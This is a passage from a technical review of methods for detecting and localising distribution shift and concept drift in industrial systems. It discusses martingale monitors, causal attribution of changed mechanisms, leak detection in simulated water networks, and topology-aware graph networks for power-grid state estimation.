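Exchangeability is a bigger problem for plants, because consecutive readings are similar, so several strange ones can occur in a row when nothing is wrong. In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) applied martingales to the errors of forecasting models on public series covering electricity, transformers, weather and traffic. With a 5% limit on false alarms, the textbook version raised an alarm in all 180 runs, though with exchangeable data it would do so in at most 9 on average. Some of those alarms may reflect real changes in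 the series, so the researchers also ran a simulation with no changes. Each forecast covered 96 steps, so consecutive forecasts shared 95 of their 96 true values. This overlap alone raised the number of runs with an alarm from 2 or 3 out of 60 to 58 or 59.

Using only every 96th error on the real series cut the share of runs with an alarm from about 65% to about 4%, but it also makes the test slower. With hourly data, the test would place one bet every four days, so thirteen bets would take about seven weeks.

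### WATCH

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) runs two martingales side by side. The main one measures how strange each reading is by the model's error, such as the absolute residual, so it needs the true label for every reading. The other measures how far each new input lies from earlier inputs and needs no labels.

WATCH begins to allow for input shift when the input martingale passes a set level. A classifier then learns to distinguish recent inputs from reference inputs, and its output gives an estimate of

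$$w(x) = \frac{\text{density of } x \text{ in recent data}}{\text{density of } x \text{ in reference data}}.$$

The main martingale then weights each reference reading by w(x) when it computes a p-value. In the pump example, w is 2 at high load and 0 at low load. If the model's errors had always been larger at high load, an unweighted martingale would count the errors after the move to high load as unusual. The weighted martingale compares them only with earlier errors at high load, so it does not grow.

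Reading the two martingales together gives a diagnosis:

| Input martingale | Weighted error martingale | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| stays low | stays low | no change found |
| grows | stays low | harmless input shift |
| grows | grows | input shift too extreme for the weights to correct |
| stays low | grows | concept drift |

The third diagnosis is the least secure. The weighted martingale can grow either because P(Y|X) has changed or because the weights are wrong. If a utility fits a larger pump and also runs it at higher flows, both martingales grow, and WATCH would attribute the concept drift to an extreme input shift. A weighted martingale that stays low doesn't prove that P(Y|X) is unchanged. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), which proposes a related check using a small labelled sample, points out that such a check can't detect a change in P(Y|X) that leaves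 the distribution of absolute residuals the same. For example, a model that always read 5 MW too high and now reads 5 MW too low has the same absolute residuals as before.

Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on medical spending, bicycle hire, superconductor properties, and corrupted photographs and handwritten digits, using shifts they created themselves. When they made the medical sample younger and better educated, which made its spending easier to predict, the unweighted martingale raised unnecessary alarms and the weighted one did not. On mildly corrupted images, weighting cut the average number of unnecessary alarms from 25.4 to 7.3 for the digits and from 34.3 to 12.2 for the photographs, with slightly more missed alarms. But the classifier used to estimate the weights has to suit the data. In a synthetic example, weights from a logistic regression that couldn't separate the old inputs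 from the new led to an alarm over a shift that weights from a neural network adjusted for.

To measure detection delay, the researchers altered the labels of the three tabular datasets to simulate concept drift. They compared WATCH with an earlier betting method that tracks how often the true value falls outside the model's prediction interval. Both methods limited the probability of ever raising a false alarm to 1%.

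| Dataset | Weighted martingale | Unweighted martingale | Interval tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 readings | 115 | 537 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 192 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

Weighting barely slowed detection, and both martingales were at least three times as fast as interval tracking. The martingales' advantage mostly disappears under a looser limit on false alarms. With an average run length of 20,000 readings, WATCH took 102, 156 and 143 readings, and the best version of interval tracking took 111, 154 and 193.

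These delays are counted in labelled readings, so at the laboratory that checks three samples a day, 116 labels would take about six weeks. The false-alarm limit also holds only if the order of past readings contains no information about the next one, which is usually not the case in a plant. The researchers added this condition in a correction to the paper, and they give a counterexample in which, without it, a gambler can profit when nothing has changed.

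In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) rebuilt WATCH and compared it with a new monitor. WATCH needed 34 to 51 readings to detect an abrupt change of rule in synthetic data. In the SEA data, where the changes are subtler, it missed three of five and took 821 and 5,506 readings to detect the other two. It also raised false alarms on two of five streams with no change, at every threshold Oda tried. These results come from a rival's reimplementation, but they are consistent with the original WATCH paper's finding that the method depends on good weights.

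Oda's monitor trains one classifier to predict whether a reading is old or new from the inputs alone, and another to predict it from the inputs and the label. If P(Y|X) hasn't changed, the label doesn't help, so any improvement is evidence of concept drift. When the first classifier can separate old from new almost perfectly, the monitor reports that the periods are "incomparable" and does not assess whether P(Y|X) has changed. That is the right response to a mode the plant has never run before. In 40 synthetic runs, the monitor gave no false alarms and missed no changes, though it took 500 to 1,650 readings to detect them. Delaying the labels by 1,000 readings delayed the detection of concept drift by exactly 1,000 readings and did not affect the detection of input shift.

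### Martingales at several points in a robot

Where labels are unavailable, monitoring several parts of a system can still give some indication of what caused a change. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo and colleagues, 2024) does this for an aircraft that uses a camera to taxi along a runway. A neural network uses each image to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline. One martingale monitors the images and another monitors these two quantities. Noise from a failing camera should affect the images first, while a new airport with a wider runway should change both the images and the aircraft's path.

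Each martingale uses the method from *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022). A small neural network receives one old and one new example in random order and guesses which is newer. If nothing has changed, it is right half the time. A correct guess multiplies the wealth by about 1.46 and a wrong one by 0.54, which makes the bet fair. Reaching 100 takes at least thirteen correct guesses. Luo and colleagues designed the method for robots that repeat a task under gradually changing conditions, with each repetition as one example.

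When Hindy and colleagues gradually degraded the images in a flight simulator, the image martingale raised an alarm after an average of 15 examples, close to the minimum of 13. The other martingale took 22 examples to detect a new airport. An older kind of martingale took 38 examples for the degraded images and 63 for the new airport. The researchers repeated the test on a real robot that floats on a granite table and uses a camera to dock. Detection took 23 examples for degraded images and 18 for a new starting position. There were no false alarms in either setting.

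Both martingales eventually respond to either change, so the diagnosis depends on which raises an alarm first. In the simulator, the diagnosis was correct every time for camera faults and new airports, and 89% of the time for a third change, a drop in brightness, which had its own martingale. The right diagnosis improved the repair. After camera noise raised the model's squared error from 0.17 to 0.89, replacing the camera brought it back to 0.18, but retraining the model on all the data only reduced it to 0.55.

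The designers had to list the likely changes in advance and choose where to look for each, so a change they hadn't thought of would get the label of whichever martingale it triggered first. Hindy and colleagues acknowledge that their categories don't correspond neatly to input shift and concept drift. Such martingales track only a model's inputs and outputs, so they would also miss the outage in the three-node grid.

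## Causal models that identify which relation has changed

The tests in the previous section can show that a relation has changed, but a plant with hundreds of sensors has thousands of relations. An operator has to trace the change to its origin to know which valve or meter to inspect.

A *causal graph* has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. For the worn valve described earlier, the arrows run from the valve's opening to the flow and from the flow to the tank level. A variable's direct causes are its parents. If the arrows form no loops and no unmeasured variable affects two of the measured ones, the joint distribution is a product with one term per variable:

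$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i).$$

For the valve, the terms are P(opening), P(flow | opening) and P(level | flow). When the valve wears, only P(flow | opening) changes, but the readings of both flow and level shift. Looking for the sensor whose readings shifted most can therefore lead to the wrong relation. *Beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) points out that a shift spreads downstream, so a variable that inherits a large shift can rank above one with a small fault of its own.

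### Dividing a change among mechanisms

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a new distribution P̃ is from an old one P. It is the average of log(P̃/P) over the new data. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum, the divergence splits into one contribution per mechanism, provided the graph stays the same:

$$D(\tilde P \,\|\, P) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} E_{\mathrm{pa}_i \sim \tilde P}\Big[ D\big(\tilde P(x_i\mid \mathrm{pa}_i)\,\|\,P(x_i\mid \mathrm{pa}_i)\big)\Big].$$

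Suppose x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and y = 2x plus normal noise of standard deviation 0.5. The coefficient then falls from 2 to 1.5. The distribution of x is the same as before, so its term contributes 0. At any given x, the average of y moves by 0.5x. For two normal distributions with equal variance, the divergence is the squared shift divided by twice the variance, so the y term contributes

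$$\frac{E[(0.5x)^2]}{2\times 0.5^2} = \frac{0.25}{0.5} = 0.5 \text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The whole change is in the y term, so the fault lies between x and y. A monitor that watched only y would have much less to go on. The variance of y falls from 4.25 to 2.5, which amounts to just 0.06 nats.

The size of a contribution depends on the parents' new values as well as on wear, because the formula averages over those values. If x also began to vary twice as widely, the same fall in the coefficient would contribute 2 nats instead of 0.5.

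*Why did the distribution change?* (Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues, 2021) uses this split to attribute a change in a whole system to individual relations. It also attributes changes in a single target, such as the mean flow through a pipe, which is harder because the contributions no longer simply add up. Suppose flow equals the valve's opening times a coefficient. The opening rises from 10 to 12 and the coefficient falls from 5 to 4. These changes nearly cancel, so the flow drops only from 50 to 48. Updating the opening first adds 10, and updating the coefficient then subtracts 12. In the opposite order, the coefficient subtracts 10 and the opening adds 8. The method averages each contribution over all orders, a rule from game theory known as the Shapley value. This gives +9 for the opening and −11 for the coefficient.

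With real data, sampling error makes every mechanism appear to change a little. The method therefore first tests whether each variable is independent of the period, old or new, given its parents. If it is, the method pools the two periods and sets that variable's contribution to zero. In simulations with two to five variables and a known graph, linear regression recovered the true contributions closely, as expected, since the relations were linear. Boosted trees, a more flexible type of model, were less accurate, especially for large changes. The only real data came from a US census, where the method attributed the income gap between men and women almost entirely to differences in occupation at the same level of education, but there was no known answer to check this against.

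Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues (2024), in *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution*, make the estimates less dependent on one good model. An engineer can estimate what the mean flow would have been with the new openings but the old valve in two ways. One is to fit a regression to the old data and average its predictions over the new openings. The other is to average the old flows, giving more weight to openings that have become common. Their estimator combines these approaches and needs only one of them to be right for each mechanism. It also needs only an ordering in which causes come before effects, not every arrow in the causal graph. But the new openings must lie within the old range, which is the same overlap condition as in the conditional test.

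Attribution is most useful when few mechanisms change at once. Barboza and colleagues describe the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which holds that most changes in distribution come from a small subset of mechanisms while the others stay stable. The hypothesis fits a worn valve, but not a shutdown in which crews overhaul thirty machines. Budhathoki and colleagues expect large systems to always have some changed mechanisms, so they measure the size of each contribution instead of only listing which mechanisms changed.

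### Mechanism changes in industrial time series

Recent methods apply these ideas to readings as they arrive. *Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) forecasts each variable from its causal parents. The PCMCI algorithm selects these parents using conditional-independence tests on past readings. In the worn-valve example, only the flow forecast is wrong, whereas a forecaster that can use every sensor might get the level wrong too.

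*CAAD* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network on normal operation to forecast all sensor readings, and combines two scores. The first is the forecast error for the tenth of the sensors with the largest errors. The second takes the derivative of each forecast with respect to each sensor's recent readings, as a measure of how strongly one sensor influences another, and compares these derivatives with their normal values. On SWaT, a water-treatment dataset, the method reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.95.

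That score measures how well the method detects abnormal moments, not whether it identifies the right relation. The derivatives also describe the trained network rather than the plant. If the network were linear, they would be constant, and a worn valve would not affect them. In a nonlinear network, they change only if the readings move to a region where the network responds differently. The forecast error is therefore more direct evidence that a mechanism has changed.

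*Distribution-free root cause analysis* (2026) uses timing instead of a graph, treating the data stream that changes first as the likely source. This is plausible for a contaminant moving slowly through pipes, but it would not help in the three-node grid, where all the flows change almost at once when a line opens.

### Explaining a classifier that tells old data from new

In *Model based Explanations of Concept Drift*, Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023) at Bielefeld University locate faults without first drawing a graph. They train a classifier to predict whether a reading comes from before or after a change, then examine which inputs the classifier relies on. One way to do this is permutation importance, which shuffles one sensor's readings and measures how much worse the classifier performs.

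Vaquet, Hinder and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Anomalies in Critical Infrastructure using Model-Based Drift Explanations*, tested this on two simulated networks. The water network, L-Town, resembles part of the old town of Limassol in Cyprus, and the area they used has 661 junctions, 764 pipes and 29 pressure sensors. They simulated leaks of 7 to 19 mm and, separately, faulty sensors. The other network was an urban low-voltage power grid with 58 nodes and 5 measuring points, where they simulated only sensor faults. They assumed a detector had already found when each fault began (for detection, see "Simulated water and power networks").

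| Method | Leaks: average steps from chosen sensor to leak | Faulty water sensors: F1 | Faulty grid sensors: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.8 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Largest change in average reading | 7.7 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| KS test on each sensor | 8.0 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Classifier: logistic regression | 9.4 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Classifier: random forest, permutation importance | 5.1 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
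| Classifier: extra trees, built-in importance | 5.6 | 0.99 | 0.66 |

The random forest chose a sensor that was on average only 19% further from the leak than the nearest one. Because sensors are sparse, a crew would still have to search a neighbourhood rather than a single pipe. Simply picking the sensor whose average pressure changed most gave the same median distance of five steps, but made more large errors. Small leaks near the point where water enters the network were hard to locate because the strong inflow hid them. The power grid was harder still because each node represents one household, which makes the readings much noisier.

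The researchers justify the method with a Bayesian network, a causal graph with a probability distribution for each variable. They add the period, old or new, as a variable T. If a sensor fails and changes in weather and demand average out, T affects only that sensor's reading. It is then reasonable to expect the classifier to rely on the faulty sensor.

For leaks, the paper simplifies the network to a chain from T to the pressure at the leak, and from there to the pressures elsewhere. In this chain, a classifier that has the pressure at the leak gains nothing from the other pressures. But most junctions have no sensor, so the pressure at the leak is usually missing. The paper therefore also proves that a leak's effect on average pressure shrinks exponentially with distance if the network damps disturbances strongly enough, which requires a damping constant below 1/(d + 1), where d is the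 largest number of neighbours any junction has. The paper's physical argument supports only a constant below 1. The Bayesian-network reasoning thus justifies the method for sensor faults and for leaks at a sensor, but the justification for other leaks depends on the damping assumption and the simulations.

*Causal Explanation of Concept Drift*, from the same group, specifies more exactly which inputs matter. An ideal classifier needs the variables whose mechanisms changed and their direct causes. In the example with x and y, it needs both, because the evidence of the fault is that y no longer fits its x. An explanation would therefore also flag x, even though x's own mechanism didn't change. No linear classifier could detect this change, since y is now too low when x is positive and too high when x is negative. This is consistent with the researchers' view that the linear models did poorly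 because they couldn't learn nonlinear relations.

To separate the changed variable from its causes, the paper runs a causal discovery algorithm on the data with time included as a variable. The variables that time points to directly in the resulting graph are the ones whose mechanisms changed. The tests used census and student records with artificial changes, not data from a plant. The algorithm recovered only 50% of the true arrows in the census data and 31% in the student data, but it linked time to the right variable in nine of ten runs when the researchers changed women's occupations and in all ten when they enrolled girls in a support programme. So finding what changed can be easier than recovering the whole graph, at least when the change is strong and there are thousands of records.

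### Changing a mechanism on purpose

A causal model can also help before deployment. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) fit a set of equations to the data, weaken one relation in small steps, and generate artificial data at each step. They then check when the deployed model becomes unacceptable and whether any monitor detects the change.

Their main test used a survey on mental health in the technology industry, not data from a plant. A classifier predicted whether a respondent had sought treatment, mainly from whether poor mental health interfered with their work. The researchers weakened the link between interference and treatment by up to 50% in 20 steps. Precision, the share of predicted treatment-seekers who had sought treatment, fell from 0.78 to 0.69. It dropped below their limit of 0.70 when the link was weakened by about 35%, with a 95%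 interval of 21% to 44% over 50 repetitions.

The paper correctly concludes that no monitor without labels gave a reliable alarm, but one of them exceeded its threshold at 14 of the 21 steps, counting the starting point. That monitor used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, another distance between distributions. The researchers attribute its alarms to sampling noise, and the design supports this explanation, because weakening the link could not affect any of the inputs. A monitor based on how well a few combined variables could reconstruct the inputs never raised an alarm.

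With immediate labels, a simple check for a drop in precision of more than 0.05 first raised an alarm at a weakening of 15%, and raised one at every step from 25% onwards. That was well before the breaking point. With labels a month late, the check raised no alarm in the simulation of about five weeks.

The simulation also helps engineers decide which relations to watch. The researchers weakened the links from the five inputs that mattered most to the classifier, and only the link from work interference had a breaking point. An engineer could run the same test on a pump or valve and put an extra meter where a modest change would harm the model most. But the current method assumes linear or logistic relations, which would fit many plants poorly.

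### Wrong graphs, hidden causes and controllers

Every attribution depends on the graph. If an engineer reversed the arrow in the example with x and y, the total divergence would still be 0.5 nats, but it would split differently:

| Assumed graph | Contribution of x | Contribution of y |
|---|---|---|
| x → y (correct) | 0 | 0.50 |
| y → x (reversed) | 0.44 | 0.06 |

Using the reversed graph attributes most of the shift to x and suggests two changes instead of one. Budhathoki and colleagues acknowledge that if the data can't determine the graph, they can't determine the contributions either. In a plant, piping diagrams and control logic can establish many of the graph's arrows. Lafrance and colleagues repeated their simulation with three other graphs, one of them deliberately implausible, and the breaking point stayed between 30% and 40%. But they were measuring how fragile a classifier is,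 not identifying which mechanism had changed.

Even with the right graph, a poor statistical model can make a stable mechanism seem to change. Barboza and colleagues used logistic regression on windows of 200 readings to estimate the relation between inputs and target. When they changed only the distribution of root variables, which have no parents in the graph, the estimated relation also changed.

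Hidden causes have a similar effect. In the data-centre example, suppose that outdoor heat raises both fan speed and chiller power by one unit per degree, and that each has independent noise of variance 1. If the temperature has a variance of 1, a regression of power on fan speed has a slope of 0.5. In a summer when the temperature has a variance of 4, the slope is 0.8. Someone using a graph that omitted temperature and had an arrow from fan speed to power would wrongly attribute the increase to the chillers. Quintas-Martinez and colleagues assume that such cases don't occur, and Barboza and colleagues note that without measurements of the hidden cause, observational data can't show that the mechanism stayed the same.

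In *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) propose tracing a shift back through the model and the data pipeline, and then to the outside world if nothing internal explains it. If no known outside cause explains it either, the result is "cannot determine", because the cause could be an internal fault or something nobody measured. They illustrate the proposal with a customer-retention system but have not evaluated it.

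Feedback control can mask a changed mechanism almost completely. Suppose a valve passes 2 cubic metres an hour for each percent of opening, and a controller keeps the flow equal to a demand of 80 to 120 cubic metres an hour. The valve then moves between 40% and 60% open. If wear reduces the flow to 1.6 cubic metres an hour for each percent, the controller compensates by opening the valve 50% to 75%. The flow and the tank level don't change, so a monitor that doesn't track the valve's position can't detect the wear. Operators would find out when demand passed 160 cubic metres an hour, the most that the worn valve can deliver.

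If the plant records the valve's position, an engineer can compare flows at openings that occur in both periods. At 55% open, the valve used to pass 110 cubic metres an hour and now passes 88. But the flow affects the level, and the level affects the controller, which sets the valve, so the arrows form a loop, which the factorisation doesn't allow. Treating each variable at each moment as a separate variable breaks the loop, because the level then affects the valve's opening a moment later. This requires readings more frequent than the controller's adjustments, because in hourly averages the correction has already happened and the flow seems to determine the opening. Methods that remove loops automatically can lose the relation. CAAD, for example, keeps only the stronger direction of any two-way link.

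Budhathoki and colleagues and Quintas-Martinez and colleagues both assume that the graph stays the same. A removed arrow causes little trouble, because an engineer can leave it in the graph and the affected variable's term will still change. A new arrow is harder to handle. If a crew installs a bypass that lets a second pump affect a flow, the old graph will show that the flow has become noisier but won't identify the pump. *Root cause analysis via difference graph discovery from linear time-series data* (2026) looks for the arrows that differ between normal and abnormal periods, though only for linear relations.

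A single topology change can also alter several mechanisms. In the three-node grid, opening line 1-2 changes the flow on every line. An analyst with meters on all three lines and a graph running from the injections to the flows would find three changed mechanisms and might look for three faults. If the graph also included the position of the switch on line 1-2, the analyst would find only one change, in the switch, provided the old data covered some hours with the line open.

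## Simulated water and power networks

Detection delays are hard to measure in working plants. A pipe can leak for months before anyone finds it, and the repair log shows only the repair date. In a simulation, the researcher sets the time, place and size of each change, and can run the same year with and without it. Vaquet, Hinder and Hammer (2024), in *Investigating the Suitability of Concept Drift Detection for Detecting Leakages*, note that no utility can measure the full state of its pipes. They add that utilities rarely publish detailed maps because these would expose weak points in critical infrastructure.

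### Leaks in L-Town

Their study uses L-Town, the simulated network used in the fault-location experiments in the previous section, which has 29 pressure sensors. They simulated 364 days of realistic water demand, with a reading every 15 minutes. They then added a single leak of 7 to 19 mm, which lasted until the end of the year, and repeated this for every pipe.

Utilities usually look for leaks by comparing measured pressures with those from a hydraulic model. This finds large leaks but usually misses small ones. It also requires data on pipe diameters, pipe roughness and real-time demand, which many utilities don't have. Vaquet and colleagues therefore tested methods that use only the pressure readings.

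They first tested whether the errors of learned models could reveal a leak. One group of models forecast the next pressure from past pressures, and another estimated each sensor's pressure from the other 28. The researchers trained both groups on two leak-free weeks, then compared their errors with and without a leak. The score was the probability that an error from a leaking network is larger than one from a leak-free network, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

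The forecasts scored about 0.5 for small leaks and stayed weak even for the largest. They depended mainly on the latest reading and those from one and two weeks earlier. A lasting leak lowers the latest reading about as much as the next one, so the forecast follows the pressure down and the error stays small. This small error fits the theoretical argument that a model's loss can stay flat while the plant changes. Estimating one sensor's reading from the others worked reasonably well for leaks of about 15 to 19 mm but was only slightly better than guessing for small ones.

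Comparing the distribution of pressures in two consecutive weeks worked much better. D3 was the most successful method. It trains a classifier to tell the older week's readings from the newer week's, and signals a change if the classifier does clearly better than chance. When the leak started at the boundary between the two weeks, D3 reliably detected even the 7 mm leaks, on which the KS and MMD tests scored lower.

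A utility doesn't know when a leak started, so the researchers also moved the boundary between the older and newer weeks of data. Three days after a leak started, when the newer week contained four days without the leak and three with it, most methods gave reasonable scores for all but the smallest leaks. D3 with a linear classifier detected the smallest leaks after five days, and its scores for large leaks were already reasonable after one day.

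A made-up example suggests why a linear classifier can find a leak that separate tests on each sensor miss. Suppose the pressures at two sensors rise and fall together with demand, with a standard deviation of 5 metres of water, while the difference between them has a standard deviation of only 0.1 metres. A leak lowers the pressure at one sensor by 0.3 metres. A KS test measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of readings before and after the leak. With 672 readings a week, the test raises an alarm at the 5% level if this gap is at least about 0.07, but the leak produces a gap of only about 0.02 at that sensor. When the test is applied to the pressure difference instead, the gap is about 0.87. A linear classifier can use this difference by giving one sensor a positive weight and the other a negative weight.

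### Why the window has to be one week

Water use follows daily and weekly cycles. When Vaquet and colleagues used one-day windows, their analysis flagged the weekends. Windows slightly shorter than a week made the measured difference swing, because the two windows being compared covered different parts of the week. With windows of two weeks or more, seasonal changes outweighed the leak. A one-week window contains each day of the week once and is short enough for the season to matter little. They also tried subtracting an average week from the data, but this worked less well and required leak-free records.

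Choosing the window this way builds some knowledge of operating conditions into an ordinary two-sample test, but only knowledge of regular cycles. A week with a public holiday doesn't match the week before it, so the test could still raise an alarm over a change that operators expect.

The results show that distribution tests can be useful in plants. This is consistent with the theory, because a leak changes the pressures that the test uses, whereas the outage in the three-node grid left the injections unchanged. A test's usefulness depends on whether the monitored sensors respond to the fault and whether the comparison removes larger, unrelated changes.

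However, the comparison with model errors was slightly uneven because the researchers applied a threshold to the error at each moment, while the distribution tests used two weeks of readings at once. Averaging the errors over a week might have narrowed the gap. The study also reports how well each method separates leaks from normal operation, but not how many false alarms a utility would get per month.

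A monitor that always compares the last two weeks with each other also has limited time to find a leak. Its signal is strongest seven days after the leak starts, when only the later week contains the leak. After fourteen days both weeks contain it, and the difference disappears. A leak that grows slowly might never produce a large difference between consecutive weeks. Keeping an old reference week would avoid this, but then seasonal changes would trigger alarms.

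### Power grids and their connection maps

Power grids change their connections far more often than water networks develop leaks. *Adaptive Spatial-Temporal Graph Learning-Enabled Short-Term Voltage Stability Assessment* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of more than 10 switching-related changes a day in China and 5 to 20 a day in France. *Topology-Aware Graph Neural Network-based State Estimation for PMU-Unobservable Power Systems* (Moshtagh, Azimian and colleagues, 2025) examines 360 snapshots of a US utility's grid over six months. The number of connected branches changed by about two, on average, from one snapshot to the next.

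Many studies of the problem concern *state estimation*, calculating the voltage at every node from a limited number of measurements. An alternating voltage has a magnitude and an angle, which describes its timing relative to the voltages at other nodes. Differences in angle between nodes drive the flow of power.

A *graph neural network* takes a connection map as input along with the readings, and each layer updates a node's values by combining them with those of directly connected nodes. When a line opens, an engineer can delete it from the map and keep the trained weights. Sadric, Pütz and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Machine Learning*, review nearly 800 papers on graph methods for power systems and describe the methods' potential to work on grids with different layouts as a key advantage.

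Papers often use phrases such as "topology-aware" to cover three different abilities. A model tolerates a change in network layout if it stays accurate without more training. It adapts if engineers or software retrain it for the new layout. The third ability is detecting a change that nobody recorded. If the record for the three-node grid still shows line 1-2 in service during an outage, a model that depends on the record can neither tolerate the outage nor adapt to it until someone notices the error.

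### Tolerating a change

Moshtagh and colleagues compared an ordinary neural network with a graph neural network on a standard 118-node test grid and a 2,000-node model of the Texas grid. Only 11 and 120 nodes, respectively, had synchronised sensors. They trained both networks with every line in service. On that layout, the average errors were:

| Grid | Ordinary network: magnitude | Graph network: magnitude | Ordinary network: angle | Graph network: angle |
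|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118 nodes | 0.161% | 0.018% | 0.230° | 0.027° |
| 2,000 nodes | 0.180% | 0.093% | 0.097° | 0.064° |

The researchers then opened the five most heavily loaded lines of the 118-node grid one at a time, leaving out any whose loss would split the grid. They also opened two or three lines at once. The ordinary network's errors grew markedly, while the graph network's stayed low, though the paper shows these errors only in charts. On the 2,000-node grid, they opened one or two lines but compared the graph network only with its own results before the change. Only the smaller grid therefore provides evidence that the graph network tolerates outages better than an ordinary network.

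The graph network's good results depend on its *attention* layer, not just the connection map. This layer learns how much weight to give each neighbour. Without it, the magnitude error on the intact 118-node grid rose from 0.018% to 0.179%, slightly higher than the ordinary network's.

The paper also derives a limit on how much the graph network's output can change:

$$\text{change in output}\le \sqrt{2}\,m\,L\,c\,w\,b^{L-1}n^{L-2}.$$

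Here m is the size of the change in the connection map, L is the number of layers, n is the number of values per node in each layer, and c, w and b limit the size of the inputs and weights. The bound only limits the change in the estimate, although the researchers present it as a limit on the error. The true voltages also change after an outage, and a model that ignored the outage completely would satisfy the bound. In the three-node grid, the prediction stayed at 60 MW and was wrong by 30 MW.

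*Robust and Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Power Systems State Estimation* (Yaniv, Golinski and Goebel, 2026) reached a less favourable conclusion about graph networks. It simulated a year on five distribution grids of 15 to 248 nodes, with redundant lines switching on and off at up to a fifth of the nodes. With sensors at 20% of the nodes, the ordinary neural network had a lower voltage-magnitude error than a standard graph attention network on every grid. On the 144-node grid, the graph network's error was 2.3 times as large, but with sensors at 90% of the nodes it was about 0.4 times as large.

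The graph networks became consistently better only when sensors covered about 60% of the nodes on the 99-node grid, 70% on the 144-node grid and 80% on the 248-node grid. When few nodes have sensors, most neighbours have no reading to pass on. A modified graph network, which uses data about each line to set the weights, narrowed the gap at low coverage. But the need for high coverage is still a serious limitation, because real distribution grids usually have few sensors.

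The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Moshtagh and colleagues had sensors at only 9% of the nodes on their smaller grid, but they designed their network to fill in missing readings from historical data. They also trained the ordinary network on a single layout, whereas Yaniv and colleagues used data that included switching. Graph networks may therefore lose some of their advantage if the ordinary network is also trained on other layouts.

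Covering every layout in the training data quickly becomes impractical as a grid grows. Caetano, Maciel and Gupta (2026), in *Admittance Sensitivity-Informed Modular GP for Scalable Topology-Adaptive Power-Flow Learning*, tested whether a model trained on small changes to a grid's layout would work on larger ones. They trained a separate statistical model for each node, using its neighbours' power injections, the properties of nearby lines and estimates of how strongly these affect the node's voltage. The training data covered the intact grid and single-line outages, and the tests included two- and three-line outages.

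| Lines out, 118-node grid | Magnitude error, share of nominal voltage | Angle error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 0.57° |
| One | 0.02% | 0.74° |
| Two | 0.03% | 1.02° |
| Three | 0.05% | 1.38° |

With three lines out, the best competing method had a magnitude error of 0.27%. However, some competing methods normally retrain on data from the new layout, which the researchers withheld to test every method without retraining. The comparison shows which method tolerates a change best, but not which would work best for an operator who has a few minutes to retrain. The proposed method also needs the new line data, so someone has to know which lines are out.

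### Tolerating a change without a map

For a different task, Deng and colleagues use a model that doesn't need a connection map. After a short circuit makes voltages drop, the model predicts whether every customer-side voltage will return to at least 80% of its nominal value within ten seconds. It uses voltages and power injections from the first half second after protective equipment clears the fault, and learns links between nodes from how similarly they respond.

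The researchers simulated two parts of a real provincial grid in South China, with 69 and 319 nodes. On the smaller one, they trained the model on cases with one or two of five lines open, then tested it on cases with one or two of five other lines open. They did the same on the larger one with fifteen lines. The table gives the share of cases that each model classified correctly.

| Model | 69 nodes, layouts in training | 69 nodes, new layouts | 319 nodes, layouts in training | 319 nodes, new layouts |
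|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned links | 99.2% | 97.7% | 99.1% | 97.5% |
| Graph network with a preset map, fine-tuned | 98.6% | 96.7% | 97.9% | 95.1% |
| Graph network with a preset map | 98.1% | 95.3% | 96.6% | 93.3% |
| Convolutional network | 95.7% | 91.5% | 93.0% | 85.1% |
| Decision tree | 89.5% | 86.4% | 86.0% | 78.2% |

The model with learned links was the most accurate throughout, even compared with a graph network fine-tuned on a few examples of the new layouts. But accuracy understates how much a new layout affects safety. On the 69-node grid, the model's accuracy was less than two percentage points lower on the new layouts than on those in its training data, but it missed 22 of 769 unstable cases instead of 3.

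### Adapting to a change

An operator who knows that the layout has changed has to decide whether to retrain. Za'ter, Sajadi and Hodge (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Multi-Task Learning Based Framework for Power System Security Assessment*, proposed an early rule for this. Their model classifies the operating conditions of a 68-node grid as secure or insecure. To compare two layouts, they compute the singular values of each, a list of numbers that summarises a matrix, and take the root-mean-square difference:

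$$\text{difference}=\sqrt{\frac{(a_1-b_1)^2+\dots+(a_n-b_n)^2}{n}}.$$

Here a and b are the two lists, each with n values. The software averages this difference over all the layouts in the training data and recommends retraining if the average exceeds 16.

The study tested 22 layouts and left one out of training. Most classifiers did far worse on that layout, and retraining fixed the problem. The threshold of 16 was chosen by experiment on this grid. One unfamiliar layout is too little evidence that the threshold separates harmless changes from harmful ones, and other grids would need their own threshold.

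Singular values also don't show where a change happened. If the matrix lists which nodes are connected, opening any one line in the three-node grid gives the same difference, 0.71. But opening line 1-2 raises the flow on the direct line from 60 to 90 MW, while opening the direct line cuts its flow to zero. The index can indicate that a layout is unusual but can't replace a check of the model's predictions.

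In *Adaptive State Estimation Under Topological Uncertainty in Unobservable Primary Distribution Systems*, Elsherif, Azimian and Pal (2026) directly measured the benefit of retraining. They simulated a 240-node distribution grid based on data from a US Midwest utility. The grid has nine switches, which allow 84 layouts, and sensors at eight sites. One neural network estimates voltage magnitudes and another estimates voltage angles.

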